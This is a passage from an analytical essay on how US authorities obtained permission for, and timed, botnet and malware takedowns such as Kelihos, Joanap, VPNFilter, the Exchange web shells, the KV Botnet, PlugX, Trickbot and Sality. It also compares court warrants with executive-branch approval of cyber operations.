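Levashov's travel probably set the date of the takedown. American prosecutors had charged him in 2009 over an earlier botnet, Storm, but dropped the case in 2014 because they could not arrest him. In March 2017 the FBI believed that he was outside Russia. Peterson did not explain the timing, but starting the takedown long before the arrest would have warned Levashov to return to Russia. The new type of warrant had been available for only four months, though the GameOver Zeus case suggests that the FBI could have carried out the takedown without it.

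### Renewing the Kelihos warrant until November

The first warrant lasted 14 days, and the FBI kept applying for new ones. Its application on 6 September 2017 was at least the ninth, and Peterson swore to another on 29 November, almost eight months after the operation began.

The permissions hardly changed. The September and November warrants allowed the FBI and two private partners, CrowdStrike and the Shadowserver Foundation, to do three things:

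- send infected computers new peer lists and job messages (the botnet's term for orders), so that they stopped their Kelihos activity and contacted a sinkhole;
- record the computers' addresses and routing information, so that internet providers could warn the owners;
- send a filter list that blocked contact with the botnet's public computers.

The FBI could not collect content, cut a computer off from the internet, or act outside the United States. It needed the filter list only for the initial takeover and had stopped using it by September, but the warrants still permitted its use.

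Peterson argued for 30-day warrants because a computer that was switched off could take weeks to check in, but the warrant of 6 September again allowed only 14 days. Eight earlier warrants of that length would have covered at most 112 of the 154 days since the first. Either the FBI had periods without a warrant, some warrants lasted longer, or the affidavit's list of earlier applications is incomplete.

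The number of infected computers contacting the sinkholes fell by nearly 80%, from 52,755 in the first nine days to 11,326 in the two weeks before 6 September. The takeover was much faster. The vast majority of infected computers were already contacting only the sinkholes by May, so the later decline mostly reflects owners cleaning or replacing their machines. The renewals kept the remaining infected computers isolated in the meantime.

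Only 5–10% of the infected computers were in the United States when the operation began. The warrants did not authorize action abroad, but infected computers share their peer lists across borders, so the FBI could hardly have limited the effects to American computers.

### Joanap, June 2018 to January 2019

North Korean hackers used Joanap to control infected Windows computers and install more malware on them. Antivirus software could already remove Joanap, but the botnet had survived since 2009, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Efforts to Map and Disrupt Botnet Used*. To map the botnet and notify the victims, the FBI and the US Air Force Office of Special Investigations ran servers that imitated infected computers, requested peer lists from other infected computers, and got added to those lists.

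The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Ex Parte Application for a Warrant* (2018) explains why the FBI had to keep returning to court. Each request covered about 30 days, twice as long as the Kelihos warrants.

| Date | What the FBI asked to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2018 | Request peer lists from infected computers | 628 addresses by 17 July, fewer than expected |
| 24 July | Also try more than 200 addresses from earlier monitoring | About a quarter already known; the rest did not respond |
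| 15 August | Also try addresses found in commercial scans of the internet | 25 infected computers among some two million addresses on the most productive port |
| 21 September | Continue for what it expected to be the last time | 11 more public computers found by 16 October |
| 17 October | Continue again, after correcting its own error | Map announced on 30 January 2019 |

Judges issued each of the first four warrants on the day an agent swore the affidavit. The agents did not use the original warrant until 13 days after they received it, so even at the start they were not waiting for the court.

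The botnet seemed to have broken into separate pockets, which was the main obstacle. Joanap apparently kept inactive computers on its peer lists and dropped active ones, which left the FBI's servers in contact with only part of the network. The FBI ran the scans to find the other pockets. To avoid searching uninfected computers, it first sent each address the opening message of Joanap's authentication procedure and continued only if the reply used the malware's encryption key.

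A coding error in the FBI's servers then made the fragmentation worse. An infected computer could query another to test whether it could itself be reached from the internet, and the FBI's servers always replied that it could not. Computers that received this reply closed the port they had been using and later opened a different one, so others lost contact with them. The FBI corrected the code on 24 September, but each computer contacted a peer only every three hours, so the connections needed time to recover, and the agents asked for another 30 days.

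The speed of the operation depended mainly on engineering. The need for court approval slowed changes of method a little, since the FBI had to get a new warrant before trying each new source of addresses. But the warrant applications gave judges a regular account of what had gone wrong, including a second error that had led the FBI to count about 151 uninfected addresses as part of the botnet.

### Sality, August 2026

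On 31 August 2026, CrowdStrike, the Shadowserver Foundation and authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania disrupted Sality, a botnet that had been active since at least 2003. *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (The Sofia Globe, 2026) reports Europol's estimate that Sality once gave its operator access to as many as a million computers. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) gives a total of more than 11 million infected devices, but Europol gave that figure for internet addresses, and one computer can have many over the years. Just over 15,000 computers were still infected at the time of the disruption.

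CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes how the operation worked. Every 40 minutes, a computer infected with Sality checked whether the public computers on its peer list were still online, and it eventually dropped those that didn't answer. CrowdStrike manipulated these checks to make infected computers discard the real entries, then inserted sinkholes in their place. It started with the public computers, and those behind routers lost their lists when they next contacted a sinkhole. CrowdStrike had to do this on two separate networks, which used incompatible versions of the protocol and different encryption keys. Meanwhile, the authorities took down the web addresses from which infected computers downloaded further malware.

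Any publicly reachable computer that answered correctly could become a Sality peer. The operator could not fix this weakness, because Sality spreads by attaching itself to program files, and a new version would have competed with the old one for the same files. But Sality checked the signatures on the malware it downloaded, which probably explains why CrowdStrike isolated the infected computers without removing anything from them. Malware that Sality had already installed kept running.

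CrowdStrike's Tillmann Werner called the Sality botnet takeover the most complex the company had conducted, according to *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026). CrowdStrike has not disclosed how long the technical work took. The detection rules it published are dated 18 August, so they were ready 13 days before the action. Europol had supported work against Sality since 2017, and the partners held weekly calls in the final weeks.

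The legal basis is also partly unknown, because it isn't clear whether a judge approved the changes to the peer lists. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* mentions the seizure of domains in the United States and action against others in the three European countries, but no remote-search warrant. In the Kelihos case, Peterson had said the law was unsettled on whether such an operation is a search or seizure at all, and the government had sought a warrant as a precaution.

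Sality probably lasted 23 years partly because stopping it was a low priority. CrowdStrike estimates that the botnet's main malware of the past eight years, which replaced cryptocurrency addresses that victims copied, stole at least $150,000, far less than the ransomware losses linked to Qakbot. Permission and engineering don't fully explain why Sality lasted so long. The work was difficult, but the protocol had barely changed in two decades, and defenders had used the same general technique against GameOver Zeus and Kelihos. The authorities announced no arrests, and the operator, whom CrowdStrike places in the Russian region of Bashkortostan, could still build another botnet.

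A new botnet might have fallbacks that are harder to block. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* describes four control channels used by Glassworm, a botnet that targeted software developers and that CrowdStrike disrupted in May 2026. The operators published their servers' addresses on one of these channels, the Solana blockchain, a public ledger whose past entries nobody can change. Police can seize a server listed there, but no registry can remove the entry or stop the operators from publishing another address.

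## VPNFilter and the Exchange web shells

VPNFilter, a botnet of home and office routers, had several ways of finding its operators' servers, as Glassworm later did. One of them was an ordinary .com domain, and in May 2018 a judge let the FBI seize it the day the FBI asked. In April 2021 the FBI got permission to delete hackers' back doors from Microsoft Exchange mail servers, and finished within about four days. These are the usual examples of fast authorization, and the judges did act fast. But the FBI had come across VPNFilter nine months before it went to court, and Microsoft had reported the attacks on mail servers 38 days before the FBI's warrant took effect.

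### VPNFilter, August 2017 to May 2018

On 21 August 2017, FBI agents in Pittsburgh interviewed the owner of an infected router. She gave them the router and let them monitor her home network, according to McKeown's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Seizure Warrant*. The agents saw the router trying to reach a particular account on Photobucket, an image-sharing site.

The next dated step came 200 days later, on 9 March 2018, when the FBI met an expert who had found two samples of router malware on VirusTotal, a site that checks suspicious files. Both samples tried to reach the same Photobucket account as the Pittsburgh router, and both contained the domain toknowall.com. A second expert analyzed the samples and worked out what the domain was for.

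McKeown swore the affidavit on 22 May, after 274 days of preparation, and the judge signed the warrant the same day. The FBI seized the domain and announced the operation on 23 May.

The malware had two main stages. The first stage survived a restart, but its job was only to find and download the second, which could steal files, run commands and destroy the router. It looked for the operators' server in three ways, which Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, described:

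1. It downloaded a picture from one of several Photobucket accounts. The operators had hidden the server's numerical address in the picture's GPS coordinates.
2. If that failed, it looked for a similar picture on toknowall.com.
3. If that failed too, it waited for the operators to send the router a specially formed message containing the address.

Toknowall.com was thus only a fallback, and seizing it didn't affect routers that could still get their picture from Photobucket. But thousands of routers were soon contacting the FBI's substitute server every day, so the Photobucket method must have been failing for many of them. The operators had bought the domain through a registrar in the Bahamas, but that didn't protect it from seizure because the registry for .com is in Virginia.

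The FBI also asked owners to reboot their routers. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Actions to Disrupt Advanced Persistent Threat 28 Botnet* explains that a reboot cleared the malware's second stage and made the first stage call out for instructions. That call now went to the FBI, which recorded the router's address but not the content of its traffic. The Shadowserver Foundation then passed the addresses to internet providers and national response teams. Recording the addresses required a separate court order, which the government obtained on 23 May, according to Courthouse News.

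### Why the FBI acted when it did

Talos had been studying VPNFilter with law enforcement for several months and had not finished when, on 8 May, it saw a sharp rise in new infections. Almost all of them were in Ukraine, where most infected devices used a different control server from those elsewhere. The malware shared an unusual encryption mistake with BlackEnergy, which hackers had used in attacks on Ukraine, including one on its power grid in 2015. VPNFilter also had a "kill" command that overwrote part of a router's built-in software, and most owners would be unable to repair the damage. Talos estimated that at least 500,000 devices in 54 countries were infected.

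Talos immediately began preparing to publish. A second rise in Ukrainian infections on 17 May confirmed the decision, and Talos published its findings on 23 May. Ukraine's security service thought the attack might be timed for the Champions League football final in Kyiv three days later. A year later, Talos listed other possible dates up to the end of June and acknowledged that nobody would ever know what the operators had planned.

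Talos's article named toknowall.com, so the FBI needed to seize the domain at about the same time or the operators would have had a warning. Fear of an attack probably drove the publication date, which in turn probably set the date of the warrant. The FBI had known about the domain since March, and a 14-page affidavit does not take ten weeks to write. It may have waited so that it could keep watching, since the operators would have learned from a seizure that they had been found.

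The warrant came fourteen days after the first Ukrainian spike. When a nearly complete investigation suddenly becomes urgent, those fourteen days are a better guide to the speed of the response than the one day the judge took.

### What the seizure left undone

The first stage stayed on the routers. Shadowserver's *VPNFilter* warned that the operators could still contact an infected router directly, though at greater risk of exposing themselves. Fully removing the malware required a factory reset and then an update to prevent reinfection, but many owners of home routers never install updates.

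About a week after the seizure, Security Affairs reported that researchers at two companies believed the operators were trying to rebuild the botnet with new infections. Infections visible to the substitute server did not peak until 24 July 2018, when Shadowserver counted 14,966, far below Talos's estimate of 500,000. One likely reason for the gap is that a router had to restart before its first stage tried to contact a server.

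The FBI took one day to seize toknowall.com, but cleaning the infected routers depended on their owners. In January 2021, more than two and a half years after the seizure, 5,447 devices were still contacting the domain, according to SecurityWeek's account of a study by the security company Trend Micro. The true number of infections was probably higher, because some networks may have blocked the domain.

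### The Exchange web shells, March and April 2021

A web shell is a small script that a hacker leaves on a server to send it commands through a web address. In January 2021, a group that Microsoft calls Hafnium and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state began using unknown flaws in Exchange to install web shells on mail servers. Microsoft reported the attacks on 2 March. Other hackers then rushed to attack servers whose owners had not yet installed Microsoft's fix. In total, the attacks may have affected 60,000 Microsoft customers, according to the warrant application attached to Lowery and McIntyre's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021).

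The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, spent March telling owners how to protect their servers. On 31 March a new scan of a list of known web shells found some still in place. Hundreds remained, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The FBI expected most of them to stay, because each had its own file name and location and many owners lacked the skill to find them.

The application was for 14 days of access starting on 9 April. The start date was 38 days after Microsoft's report but only nine after the scan, so the last part of the preparation and the judge's approval together took at most nine days. On 13 April prosecutors asked the court to unseal the papers because the operation was over.

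The hackers had protected their web shells with passwords, which the FBI had obtained. The public version of the application leaves out how. The agents planned to do the following on each server:

1. Open the web shell at its address and enter the hackers' password.
2. Copy the web shell as evidence.
3. Send a command through the web shell that deleted the web shell's own file.

The FBI had tested the delete command on its own server and found that it removed the web shell without affecting anything else. It also reviewed the code and briefed an outside expert to make sure the command would not harm Exchange. This is reasonable testing for a command that deletes one named file, although no test could cover every server's configuration.

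The warrant did not let agents copy any other content or change how the server worked, so they could not install Microsoft's fix. A server that its owner had not updated could be hacked again the next day. Alston & Bird also pointed out that other malware might remain.

Agents normally have to give the owner of searched property a copy of the warrant. The FBI asked to delay this until 9 May at the latest, arguing that the hackers might change the web shells if they learned of the plan. It planned to then email the owners whose contact details were public and publish a general notice for the rest. The secrecy lasted only about four days.

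### Cyclops Blink, March 2022

The hackers behind VPNFilter replaced it with Cyclops Blink, which seems to have appeared by June 2019, about a year after the FBI seized toknowall.com. The US government attributes both botnets to Russian military intelligence, the GRU. Cyclops Blink infected WatchGuard firewalls and ASUS routers. Some of the firewalls served as command-and-control devices for thousands of others.

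American and British agencies published a warning on 23 February 2022, and WatchGuard released a removal tool the same day. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet*, owners cleaned thousands of devices, but most of the original infections remained in mid-March. A court authorized the operation on 18 March, 23 days after the warning.

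The FBI copied and removed the malware only from the command-and-control devices and closed the ports the GRU had used to manage them. It did not touch the thousands of other devices in the botnet, which lost contact with their operators but stayed infected. This meant the FBI had to change far fewer innocent people's machines. The approach worked because the GRU ran its command and control on hacked firewalls that the FBI could identify and reach.

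### The KV Botnet, December 2023

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government says China sponsors, used the KV Botnet to hide the origin of its attacks on American infrastructure. The botnet consisted mostly of old Cisco and NetGear routers that no longer received security updates. A restart removed the malware but left the router open to reinfection.

An agent swore the FBI's application by telephone on 6 December 2023, and the judge issued the warrant at 8:48 that evening. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* traces the public warnings back to 24 May, 196 days before the warrant, when the United States and four allies published an advisory on Volt Typhoon. But that advisory covered the hackers and their use of routers in general. Researchers at the network company Lumen publicly tied this particular set of routers to Volt Typhoon less than two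 months before the Justice Department announced the operation on 31 January 2024, according to SecurityWeek. When Lumen did so, the FBI had either obtained its warrant or was about to.

The FBI used the botnet's own commands to find infected routers and delete the malware. It also changed the routers' settings to block contact with the rest of the botnet. It had first tested the deletion on every type of Cisco and NetGear router it had found in the botnet, and this testing must have taken much longer than the judge's decision. Restarting a router undid the protective changes, so owners who didn't want them could easily remove them, but anyone who restarted for another reason would lose the protection without knowing it.

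The FBI later reused almost the same affidavit to apply for further warrants against the botnet. One change was that the later versions covered infected routers anywhere in the United States instead of listing particular routers in Texas.

### PlugX, August 2024 to January 2025

PlugX let hackers steal files from Windows computers. The FBI had known of it since at least 2012. One version spread through USB drives, and the FBI attributed that version to Mustang Panda, a group it believes the Chinese government pays.

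Every computer infected with this version contacted a single server, whose address was written into the malware. French police gained access to that server. The malware had a built-in command to delete itself, so whoever controlled the server could clean the computers without writing new code. The FBI tested the command and arranged with the French to send it.

The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure Warrant* dates the first warrant to 28 August 2024. The server requested each infected computer's IP address and then, under the American warrants, sent the delete command only to computers in the United States. This kept the operation within the court's territory better than the Kelihos peer lists or the Qakbot uninstaller had.

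The FBI obtained nine warrants covering a period that ended on 3 January 2025, according to Audacy's *Feds run operation to remotely remove malware from more than 4,000 computers*. Nine 14-day terms make 126 days, and the whole period was 128, so the FBI seems to have renewed its permission with hardly a gap, which it had not managed in the Emotet case. The operation took four months to clean 4,258 computers because, as with Emotet, each computer had to contact the server first.

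The public warning is hard to date because researchers had tracked Mustang Panda for years. The FBI counted American addresses contacting the server from September 2023, about a year before the first warrant. The delay probably depended mostly on French access to the server and the agreement to share it.

### The operations of 2026

On 7 April 2026 the Justice Department announced Operation Masquerade, against a GRU unit that had changed the settings of TP-Link routers. The altered routers sent some users to fake versions of sites such as Microsoft's webmail, where the GRU collected their passwords. The department's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network* describes commands sent to the routers that gathered evidence, restored the normal settings and blocked the method the GRU had used to get in. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research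 center, helped test the commands. Owners could reverse the changes these commands made with a factory reset.

The GRU had been hacking these routers since at least 2024, possibly two years or more before the FBI acted. The Justice Department did not announce the date of court approval for this operation or for Gootloader that November, so we can't tell from either case whether approval has become faster.

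### From public warning to warrant

| Operation | First public warning | Warrant | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPNFilter | 23 May 2018 | 22 May 2018 | Warrant came one day earlier |
| Exchange | 2 March 2021 | In effect from 9 April 2021 | 38 days |
| Cyclops Blink | 23 February 2022 | 18 March 2022 | 23 days |
| KV Botnet | 24 May 2023, about the hackers | 6 December 2023 | 196 days |
| PlugX | No clear date | 28 August 2024 | Probably years |
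| Operation Masquerade | No clear date | Date not announced | Unknown |

The interval did not clearly shorten with practice. It fell from 38 days for the Exchange operation to 23 for Cyclops Blink in 2022, but the two are not quite comparable. Microsoft chose when to publish the Exchange report, whereas the FBI helped write the Cyclops Blink warning and had begun contacting owners before it appeared. That gave the FBI a head start that the table does not show. The KV Botnet operation then took far longer than either.

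Practice does seem to have shortened the paperwork. The FBI could copy its legal arguments from one application to the next, and renewals needed only a few new facts. But judges had little room to get faster, since the VPNFilter warrant in 2018 and the KV Botnet warrant in 2023 each took them less than a day.

In the Exchange and Cyclops Blink cases, the FBI spent most of the interval deliberately waiting for owners to clean their own machines. For Exchange, the wait took 29 of the 38 days. It was sensible, since thousands of owners did act, which left the FBI fewer machines to enter. In an emergency the FBI could skip the wait, but it's unclear how much time that would save, because its court papers don't show how much of the technical work it does in the meantime. For the KV Botnet and PlugX, the slow parts were probably finding the infected devices, testing on them and gaining access to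 a server. Practice helps less with those steps because each botnet is built differently.

### Changing computers without asking their owners

The FBI changed victims' servers and routers without asking them first, which is why Alston & Bird described the Exchange operation as apparently a new approach. An owner might object that the police should not alter an innocent person's computer, even to help, or that a mistake could break it.

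The government gives its legal answer in the KV Botnet affidavit. The Supreme Court held in *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978) that police with a warrant can search an innocent person's property if it probably contains evidence of a crime. The FBI argued that the hacked router, and not only the malware on it, is a tool of the crime, so agents could also change its settings. This is a good argument that a judge can issue such a warrant, but it doesn't settle whether the FBI should ask the owner first when it has time.

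Asking owners for consent first would usually be slow. In the Coreflood case, the FBI had consent from just 24 organizations after two months of asking. Many owners of hacked routers would be hard to identify, and some would reasonably suspect that an email from the FBI was a fraud. Attackers could also use any web shell or infected router left in place against people other than the device's owner. I think these reasons justify acting without consent when the change is small, well tested and easy to reverse.

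But the changes have become more extensive. The Exchange warrant prohibited any alteration of how the server worked. By the KV Botnet operation, the FBI was changing router settings, and in 2026 it changed them on thousands of routers, according to iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies*. If any device that criminals have misused counts as a tool of their crime, the argument sets no obvious limit on what agents could change. In practice, the limits are what the FBI chooses to request and what the judge, who hears only the government, approves.

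Owners can challenge an operation only if they learn about it. The rule on notice requires "reasonable efforts", which the Congressional Research Service says prosecutors have met by, for example, posting public notices and asking internet providers to notify their customers. But a provider may not pass the message on, and few people check the FBI's website for notices about their routers.

The periods of secrecy have also grown longer. Secrecy lasted about four days for Exchange and eight weeks for the KV Botnet. For PlugX it lasted more than four months, because the FBI argued that publicity would let the hackers change the malware on computers it had not yet cleaned. That argument is strong only if the hackers could still use the server, and the FBI did not say whether the French police had shut them out. Meanwhile, people whose computers the FBI had cleaned in September did not know that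 somebody might have been stealing their files.

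## Military orders and interagency review in the Trickbot and Kaseya cases

The FBI asked a judge before it changed routers and mail servers in the United States. The US government can act against computers abroad without going to court. In those cases, the executive branch approves its own operations under presidential directives that are usually classified. This process leaves no public affidavits or warrants, so most of the evidence on how long it takes comes from officials' remarks. Many of those officials had a stake in the rules.

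### Interagency review under the 2012 directive

President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) in 2012. It was top secret, but the text is now public as the White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*. It mainly concerned operations that manipulate, disrupt or destroy computers or data outside the government's own networks.

The president personally had to approve any operation likely to have "significant consequences", such as deaths, retaliation against the United States or serious economic harm. Operations likely to have effects inside the United States also needed the president's approval. For the rest, the agency in charge had to coordinate with other departments, including State, Justice and Homeland Security, and with the intelligence agencies. Policy questions that they could not settle went up a ladder:

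1. a working group on cyber operations, run by the National Security Council's staff;
2. an interagency policy committee;
3. the Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-ranking officials;
4. the Principals Committee, made up of the heads of departments.

The directive required only unresolved questions to go up through these levels of review. But Brigadier General Alexus Grynkewich, then on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, described a process that went "all the way up" and that anyone could stop at any point. The two descriptions are compatible, because any agency could create an unresolved question by objecting. The directive set no deadline for resolving one, so an agency could block an operation by continuing to disagree.

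The closest thing to a published approval time comes from Gary Corn, formerly the senior lawyer at Cyber Command, the military command for operations in cyberspace. Corn (2021), in *National Security Decision-Making in the Age of Technology*, wrote that deliberations over cyber operations took "months to years" until 2018. He gave no dates for particular operations, and he favored the approval system that replaced the one he was describing. Still, even the low end of his range is far longer than the court approval to seize VPNFilter's domain, which took less than a day.

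Some of the delay had a purpose, because agencies had to weigh the risk of retaliation, the loss of intelligence sources and the effect on uninvolved people. They also needed consent from any country where they expected effects, except for military action that the president had approved, self-defense, and cases in which the president waived this requirement. A judge deciding whether to issue an American warrant considers few of these questions.

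PPD-20 also let the defense secretary, or another agency head with the right authority, act in an emergency without the president's prior approval if there was no time to get it. The official then had to report to the president as soon as feasible. The threat had to involve imminent loss of life, or significant damage with a lasting national impact on, for example, critical infrastructure. Ordinary network defense and law enforcement had to be too slow or inadequate, and the operation had to be unlikely to cause significant consequences. A botnet that steals bank passwords would probably not have met these conditions, however many computers it had infected.

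### Delegation to the Defense Department in 2018

In August 2018 President Trump replaced PPD-20 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which is still classified. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2020 that it allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for time-sensitive military operations. According to Corn, the department that receives this authority also runs the coordination with other agencies, which the National Security Council used to do. Other agencies can still object but no longer control the process.

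Agencies were slow to agree on this change. John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, later described the interagency process as "frozen solid", with other departments trying to keep control over the Pentagon and the Pentagon refusing any oversight.

Officials agree that NSPM-13 is faster, but none has published a typical approval time. In 2019 Grant Schneider, the federal government's chief information security officer, called it "far more streamlined", according to WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*. The number of operations offers some indirect support, since the White House could hardly have debated thousands of missions one at a time. By 2021 Cyber Command had acknowledged dozens of operations against foreign hacking and influence campaigns, and in 2025 it carried out more than 8,000 missions, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber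 Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). The two figures probably count different things, because the command also defends military networks, so they cannot show how much faster approval became.

Congress waited more than 17 months to see the memorandum, MeriTalk reported. After reading it, Representative Jim Langevin said he was more confident that the necessary checks were in place.

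The main dispute since then has been about operations that affect uninvolved countries. Suppose Russian hackers attack from a rented server in a country that knows nothing about it. The Pentagon wants to disable the server at once, while the State Department wants a say in whether to tell that country's government. In 2022 the Biden administration reached an agreement to give State more influence over these notifications, according to CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops*. The president had not signed it when the article was published, and its details were secret.

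Corn argued that requiring the White House to decide each case would defeat the purpose of delegation, though he did not object to notification in general. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, replied that speed was not the only concern. A country might see an operation as a violation of its sovereignty, and other governments could cite it to justify operations of their own. Daniel proposed that broader and more senior groups review operations with greater diplomatic risk or more destructive effects.

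Daniel's proposal does not have to be slow, because officials could decide in advance which countries to notify, and about what kinds of operation, and leave only unusual cases for the White House. PPD-20 had called for policy decisions broad enough to guide later proposals with similar risks. But a new kind of target is by definition an unusual case, so earlier decisions would help little with the first operation against one.

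### The rules in 2026

The second Trump administration wants faster and more frequent operations. In its cyber strategy of 6 March 2026, it promised to use the full range of defensive and offensive operations, according to Skadden's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term* (2026) reported that Trump signed an executive order the same day telling agencies to prioritize online fraud and international criminal groups.

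NSPM-13 was due for review as part of the strategy, according to Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*. Katie Sutton, now a senior Pentagon cyber official, had called for this at her confirmation hearing. The Record's *DOD cyber policy nominee vows to ‘revaluate’ offensive cyber guardrails* quotes her as saying that the Pentagon had to respond to faster attacks and to the effects of AI. Any changes may be secret, like the memorandum, but the formal chain of command is public and runs from the president through the defense secretary to the head of Cyber Command. Before taking over the command, Rudd told senators in *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd, USA* that its national mission force would impose consequences on attackers "when directed by the President".

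A second route opened on 12 August 2026, when Trump signed a memorandum that allows private American companies to hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) sets out the approval process:

1. A vetted company proposes an operation to the National Coordination Center, a federal body that already existed.
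2. Officials check that the target is a foreign criminal group and that the operation does not interfere with the work of other agencies.
3. The Justice Department makes sure that any activity directed at Americans first gets the authorization it needs, from a judge if necessary.
4. Two directors, one from Justice and one from Homeland Security, consult each other, and the company must have written approval before it acts.

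The directors cannot approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure someone or to amount to a use of force under international law. A company that finds it has hit an American computer by mistake must stop and report it immediately.

Two directors should be able to decide faster than four levels of committee, but the memorandum sets them no time limit. The checks in the second step also involve the State, Treasury and Defense departments and the intelligence agencies, many of the same bodies that could delay an operation under PPD-20. Detailed procedures were due within 60 days, by 11 October, and the first progress report is due in February 2027. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* found that the memorandum left out details that the program's success depends on. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, argues that executives of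 companies large enough to make a difference are unlikely to accept the program's poorly defined legal and operational risks.

### Two operations against Trickbot

Trickbot had infected more than a million computers since 2016. Its operators stole from bank accounts and spread ransomware. In autumn 2020 American officials feared that somebody would use it to disrupt the presidential election, and both Cyber Command and Microsoft attacked it within three weeks.

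| | Cyber Command | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Internal government approval; date unknown | Order from a federal court in Virginia, 6 October 2020 |
| First known action | 22 September | 12 October |
| Method | False settings sent to infected computers; false records added to the operators' database | Servers disconnected by the companies hosting them |
| Expected result | Temporary disruption | Loss of the operators' infrastructure before the election |

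Cyber Command attacked Trickbot from inside the botnet. On 22 September, infected computers received a new configuration file that gave their control server's address as "localhost", as Vumetric's *US Cyber Command and Microsoft Are Both Disrupting TrickBot* (2020) explains. That address refers to the computer itself, so computers with the file could no longer find the operators. Krebs on Security reported on 2 October that somebody had sent such a command twice in ten days and filled the operators' database with millions of records of invented victims. A week later, four officials told The Washington Post that Cyber Command was responsible.

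We don't know when Cyber Command proposed the operation or who approved it, so we can't tell how long approval took. Cyber Command sent its instruction to all infected computers, some of which were presumably in the United States. When the FBI's partners changed malware on American computers in the Emotet case a few months later, the FBI obtained warrants first. Under PPD-20, an operation likely to have effects inside the country would have needed the president's approval unless it qualified as an emergency. Whether NSPM-13 has the same requirement is secret.

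Microsoft asked a court for an order against Trickbot on 6 October and got it the same day. It argued that the malware infringed its intellectual property by posing as parts of Windows, according to Risky Business' *Cyber Command and Microsoft pile in on TrickBot*. The order let Microsoft and its partners disable the IP addresses of the botnet's servers, block access to the data on those servers and cut off all services to the operators, according to Microsoft's account, quoted by Schneier (2020) in *US Cyber Command and Microsoft Are Both Disrupting TrickBot*. Microsoft publicly announced the action six days later and, according to Proofpoint (2020), disconnected servers at 19 IP addresses that day.

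According to MSSP Alert, the two operations were reportedly not coordinated. Microsoft probably lost the element of surprise as a result, because Trickbot's operators had been under obvious attack for two weeks when it went to court. But the operators had not abandoned their servers, and Microsoft still found most of them.

By 18 October Microsoft had disabled 62 (90%) of the 69 servers it had first identified. Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) gives a higher figure, 94%, for all the critical infrastructure, including servers the operators had tried to add since the action began. If both percentages count servers, the operators must have tried to add at least about 40 in the 12 days after the court order, because even if Microsoft had disabled every new server, it would have taken that many to raise the total to 94%. Microsoft was keeping up, but it had to find and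 disable several new servers a day to do so.

Proofpoint concluded on 20 October that both operations had only a short-term impact. CyberScoop reported that Cyber Command had aimed for a temporary disruption and assumed that the operators would regroup. A few weeks of disruption before an election might have been worth the effort, although it is hard to prove that the disruption prevented an attack. Trickbot survived and helped bring Emotet back about a year later.

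With military approval, the operation did not need a judge, but it still needed arrests and continuous follow-up. It is unclear whether military approval saved any time, since the court took no more than a day and Cyber Command's approval could have taken anywhere from hours to months.

### The Kaseya decryption key

In July 2021 the obstacle was a choice between two useful actions. On 2 July the ransomware group REvil attacked customers of Kaseya, which makes software for managing other businesses' computers. The attack locked the data of nearly 1,500 organizations, including schools and hospitals. The FBI secretly got into REvil's servers and obtained a key to the locked data, but did not share it with Kaseya until 21 July.

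The FBI has not said when it got the decryption key for the Kaseya attack. Many accounts say it withheld the key for 19 days or nearly three weeks, but CRN's *FBI Delayed Helping Kaseya Ransomware Victims For Weeks* counts the 19 days from the attack. The FBI must have held the key for less time than that, unless it was already in REvil's servers on the day of the attack.

The FBI kept the decryption key because it was planning an operation against REvil and did not want to warn the group. According to a Washington Post report quoted in Schneier's *FBI Had the REvil Decryption Key*, other agencies agreed to the delay, and a government assessment had found the harm less severe than first feared. FBI Director Christopher Wray told Congress that the agencies decided "as a group, not unilaterally" and that the key had needed testing, according to CPO Magazine. At a House hearing in November,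 Bryan Vorndran, who led the FBI's cyber division, described the decision as a question of the public's long-term interests, MeriTalk reported.

The planned operation never happened because REvil's servers went offline on 13 July, before the FBI could act, according to Tech Newsday's *FBI Withheld REvil Decryption Key, Victims Left Panicking* (2021). Channel Futures' *FBI Withholding Kaseya Ransomware Decryption Key Had 'No Bearing' on REvil* reports that the US government did not cause the shutdown. CPO Magazine suggests that the group may have noticed the intruders in its servers, which would mean the secrecy had already failed.

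Analysts estimated that the victims could have avoided millions of dollars in recovery costs if the FBI had shared the key immediately. A key also loses value every day, because victims pay the ransom, restore their data from backups or give up on it.

Members of Congress were quick to criticize the FBI. Langevin argued that helping victims should come before disrupting the criminals, SC Magazine reported. On 29 September the leaders of the House Oversight Committee (2021) wrote to Wray about the delay, citing an estimate that ransomware had cost the United States more than $19 billion in 2020. They asked whether the FBI's strategy adequately addressed the problem, according to ITPro's *US wants answers over FBI delay in helping Kaseya ransomware victims*.

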